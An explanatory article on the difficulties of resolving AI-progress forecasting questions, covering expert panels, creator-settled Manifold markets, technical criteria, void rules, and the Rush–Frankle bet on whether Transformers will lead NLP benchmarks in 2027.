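| Chance of rapid progress | Share who will say "rapid" if it happens | Share who will say "rapid" if it doesn't | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 15% | 23% |
| 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

The last panellist thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as the first does, but expects half the panel not to recognise it. If a majority vote had settled the question instead, the three panellists would have entered forecasts of 10, 23 and 0 percent. An organiser who wants to know what experts believe should ask them directly, and separately ask for a prediction about the panel, which can be scored.

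The panellists who vote in 2030 may also see AI differently than they did when they made their predictions. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that its experts and superforecasters expected a greater impact from AI than they had about nine months earlier.

### Markets that their creators settle

On Manifold, anyone can create a market, and the creator normally decides the outcome. The market *By EOY 2026, will it seem as if deep learning hit a wall...* concerns a slowdown by the end of 2025 and is due to resolve around the end of 2026. Its creator, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, will decide the outcome by his own reading of "consensus opinion". If necessary, he will look for the best available poll and explain to respondents what he means by a wall. In September 2024, 164 traders put the chance at 23 percent.

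Mowshowitz defines a wall as progress that has "slowed greatly" compared with 2021 to 2023. The traders disagreed about what this covers. One wrote that deep learning can't have hit a wall if it keeps improving steadily. Another replied that steady improvement fits the definition if it is slow enough. A third asked how to treat small gains that take much more money and work each time. Poll respondents could disagree in the same way, so a trader has to guess how they will read the phrase as well as the state of AI.

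A similar market avoids the poll but has worse problems. In Manifold's *In 2026, will it be apparent deep learning hit a non-transient wall...*, the creator will compare the benchmark scores of the best models of 2025 and 2026, but he does not say how large a difference is "significant". His rule also seems to be the wrong way round, because the market resolves as "no" if there has been no significant progress, which is what one would expect from a wall. Traders who follow the title should therefore bet the opposite way from those who follow the rule. The price was 21 percent in December 2025, but with only nine traders it is hard to say what it measured.

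A market can also lose its creator, as happened to *Will we get AGI before 2026?* and several related markets when the user RemNi deleted their account. A moderator then collected what people had said about the resolution criteria and disclosed a conflict of interest, as they were betting heavily on "no". The two standards under discussion were an extreme Turing test, in which judges try hard to tell an AI from a person by questioning both, and an AI that could replace a remote worker. The moderator expected the remote-worker standard to be harder to meet, so choosing it would have helped their own bets. But choosing the Turing test would have been unfair to traders who had bet on "no" because RemNi had seemed unwilling to accept any Turing test.

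Another market, *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI?*, relies on a yearly poll run by its creator. He took a break from the site when one of these polls was due, and a trader ran a replacement. The market can stay open until 2050, so it may need many more volunteers to do the same.

### The decades before a vote

Barnett's question may stay open until the end of 2099. If an organiser has a 3 percent chance each year of closing down or losing interest, the chance that it is still running the question after 30 years is 0.97³⁰, or about 40 percent. People then have less reason to forecast carefully, since they will probably never get a score. This doesn't bias forecasts towards "yes" or "no" if the organiser's survival has nothing to do with AI. LEAP has a mild version of the problem, because its monthly surveys run through 2028, according to a summary posted under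 its announcement, but the vote on AI's limitations is due at the end of 2030.

A forecaster also has to guess whom the organiser will invite. In the earlier example with five seats, a panel with four deep-learning researchers had an 87 percent chance of a "yes" majority, and a panel with one had a 30 percent chance. If she finds the two panels equally likely, her forecast is about 59 percent, even if she knows exactly what the system is. An organiser who has bet on the question could profit by picking a panel likely to vote the same way. That is a good reason to name the panel when the question opens and to bar the organiser from betting.

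Few of the invited experts may answer. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* puts the response rates of the AI Impacts surveys at 21 percent in 2016 and 17 percent in 2022. At the 2022 rate, an organiser who invited 20 researchers could expect three or four replies. A group that small is less likely than a larger one to reach a "yes" verdict when the claim is true, and more likely to reach one when the claim is false.

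The meaning of the words can also change. LEAP's experts disagreed about meanings even within the same survey. Those who thought AI likely to "substantially assist" in solving a famous mathematical problem tended to read the phrase broadly, while those who thought it unlikely tended to read it narrowly. On a question about AI-discovered drugs, one expert asked whether random forests, an older method that combines many decision trees, count as AI.

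Over decades, people may also stop mentioning a technique because everyone uses it. One LEAP expert predicted that scientists will come to take AI for granted, as they do computers, and leave it out of their abstracts. By 2050, "deep learning" might similarly refer only to the networks of the 2020s, and a panel might answer "no" about a system that fits the 2020 definition. Printing the original definition on the ballot would help, but the panel would still have to apply it to methods developed after it was written.

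### When there is no better arbiter

The creator of the yearly AGI poll has a good reply to much of this. There are many proposed tests for AGI, and nobody knows which of them people will eventually accept, so he leaves the definition to whoever answers the poll in the future.

A standard written in advance can turn out badly. Manifold traders gave a 76 percent chance that Metaculus' published standard for general AI is too weak. Only seven people had traded, so the number deserves little weight. But the standard could still be too weak, and a forecaster who predicts when a system will meet a weak standard is no closer to predicting AGI than one who predicts a poll's result.

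The defence works best when the question is partly about how people use a word. If experts know everything about a hybrid system and still disagree about whether it "rests on" deep learning, measuring it further won't settle the matter. The formula at the start of this section assumes that the claim is true or false independently of the vote. That assumption fails for borderline systems, where the experts' vote may be as good an answer as there is.

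That defence is much weaker when the dispute is about facts. A funder of safety research wants to know whether methods for neural networks will work on the first AGI, and that depends on what the network inside it does. The organiser should have someone find out what the network does, and use the vote only for the part of the dispute that is about words.

### Technical criteria

The most obvious alternative to a poll is a published test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared forecasts for five benchmarks of AI research skills directly with the scores that systems achieved, without a vote. The median forecast was mostly accurate.

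Resolution criteria do not always settle a forecast promptly. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of them (62 percent) had resolved unambiguously (Open Philanthropy, 2023). Some of the other 42 were not yet due.

Criteria may also contain a poll of their own. The XPT had a second question about advanced AI, in which one system had to meet four conditions:

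- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges actively try to expose it;
- answer questions competently in many fields;
- solve programming problems of the kind that come up in job interviews;
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play.

The median date was 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts. Three of the conditions depend on scores, but a few human judges decide the result of the Turing test, and their number and skill affect it much as they would in a poll.

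None of these conditions depends on how the system works, so an organiser who wants to know about deep learning needs a different kind of test. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* has one for the Transformer, a network which uses *attention* to combine information from different parts of a text by computing how relevant each part is to the others. Under the market's rules, a system counts as a Transformer if attention layers do most of this combining. In February 2026, traders put the chance that the first AGI would be a Transformer at 44 percent. That is compatible with 95 percent for deep learning, since many deep learning networks are not Transformers.

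The rule is much clearer than "based on", but someone has to decide how to measure "most", and nobody outside the company can measure it if the design is secret. Other creators use criteria for only part of the decision. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027...* is a market on whether that model will resemble a Transformer. A list of components defines the architecture, but the creator alone chooses which model is the most capable.

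### A panel that sees the evidence

A small panel can work better than a large poll if its members inspect the system and publish their reasons. *Long list of AI questions*, a collection of proposed forecasting questions, gives a "resolution council" this kind of role. The council's best estimate settles one question about how much less computing power later systems will need to match earlier results. This method suits quantities that nobody can look up but a few people could work out with time and data.

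Inspection lets forecasters enter numbers closer to what they believe. If it raises the chance of a correct "yes" from 90 to 97 percent and lowers the chance of a mistaken one from 20 to 5 percent, a forecaster who is 97 percent sure the true answer is yes should enter 94 percent instead of 88. If the panel publishes its reasons, outsiders can also check whether its members disagreed about the system or about the definition.

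The panel's voting rule also matters. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?* counts a success if either "Eliezer or Paul" acknowledges it, meaning Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two AI safety researchers who have long disagreed about how suddenly AI will advance. If each had a 90 percent chance of acknowledging a real success and a 5 percent chance of acknowledging a false one, and they judged independently, this rule would have a 99 percent chance of counting a real success and about a 10 percent chance of counting a false one.

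| Rule | "Yes" after a real success | "Yes" after a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Either judge is enough | 99% | 9.75% |
| Both must agree | 81% | 0.25% |

If a "yes" from either judge is enough, one stubborn judge can't block the result, but requiring both to agree guards against a hasty "yes". For deep learning, an organiser could appoint one supporter and one critic, who would choose a third judge to decide if they disagreed.

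A forecast can also be settled more loosely, using whatever experts happen to say. One Manifold market on whether AGI will need anything beyond Transformers will be settled using "statements from leading AI researchers", published research and developments at the major companies. These criteria don't define who counts as leading, and researchers who make public statements may not have studied the system.

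### Percentages and void questions

Manifold lets a creator resolve a market at a percentage instead of yes or no. The creator of the market on Metaculus' standard may do this if he is unsure, and would probably use the average answer of "a couple of AI safety researchers I like".

With a panel of five, settling a forecast at the percentage of "yes" votes makes the result less sensitive to one person than a majority rule does. If one "yes" voter changes her mind after a three-to-two vote, the majority verdict flips from yes to no, while the percentage moves from 60 to 40. But forecasters again have to predict a share of votes, like the LEAP panellists. Someone who is certain that the system is deep learning would have to enter 60 percent if she expected two experts to vote "no".

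Voiding the question avoids a forced answer, but it changes what the forecast means, because forecasters are scored only if the question gets a verdict. A forecaster might expect a clear deep-learning system with 80 percent probability and a disputed hybrid with 20 percent. If the clear system always gets a "yes", and the hybrid is equally likely to get a "no" or have the question voided, she should forecast 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.10), or 89 percent. Voiding difficult cases more often makes the remaining forecasts look more confident.

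### The wager on Transformers

A bet between the researchers Sasha Rush and Jonathan Frankle will soon show how well people can judge a system by its type of architecture. The CS224U podcast's *Podcast episode* introduces Rush as a professor at Cornell Tech and a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face. They bet on whether a "Transformer-like model" will still hold the state of the art in most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing on 1 January 2027.

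Two forecasting sites have questions on this claim. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, which follows the wager, stood at 64 percent in April 2026 with 129 traders. Metaculus's *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks...* (2024) stood at 98 percent in October 2025 with 19 forecasters.

Doubts about the verdict alone can't plausibly explain a 34-point gap. A trader who was 98 percent sure of the claim would enter 64 percent only if she expected the poll to confirm a true claim at most two-thirds of the time. The two groups probably also disagreed about the research, and they answered half a year apart. Both numbers are less reliable because few people took part on Metaculus and Manifold uses play money.

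The word "Transformer-like" is difficult to interpret. One trader asked about mixtures of experts, networks that send each piece of text through only some of their parts. Another trader passed the question to Rush, who reportedly answered that such a network counts if the experts inside it are Transformers. That seems sensible, but the answer was second-hand, and Rush is one of the two people with a stake in the bet.

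Another trader brought up Jamba, a language model that is harder to classify. It mixes attention layers with layers that carry a running summary of the text forward, and only about one layer in eight used attention in the original version. Jamba is not a Transformer under the "most of the combining" rule if we count by layers, but it might be one under the wager's wording, because it needs attention to work well and resembles a Transformer in most other respects.

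If an ordinary Transformer leads most benchmarks on 1 January 2027, Rush and Frankle can settle the bet without deciding any of this. If a hybrid like Jamba leads, they will face the same kind of decision as a panel classifying the first AGI. Their task would be easier than the panel's in one respect, because both know the subject and can talk to each other. But if the leading company keeps its design secret, they may not be able to find out what kind of system they are judging.
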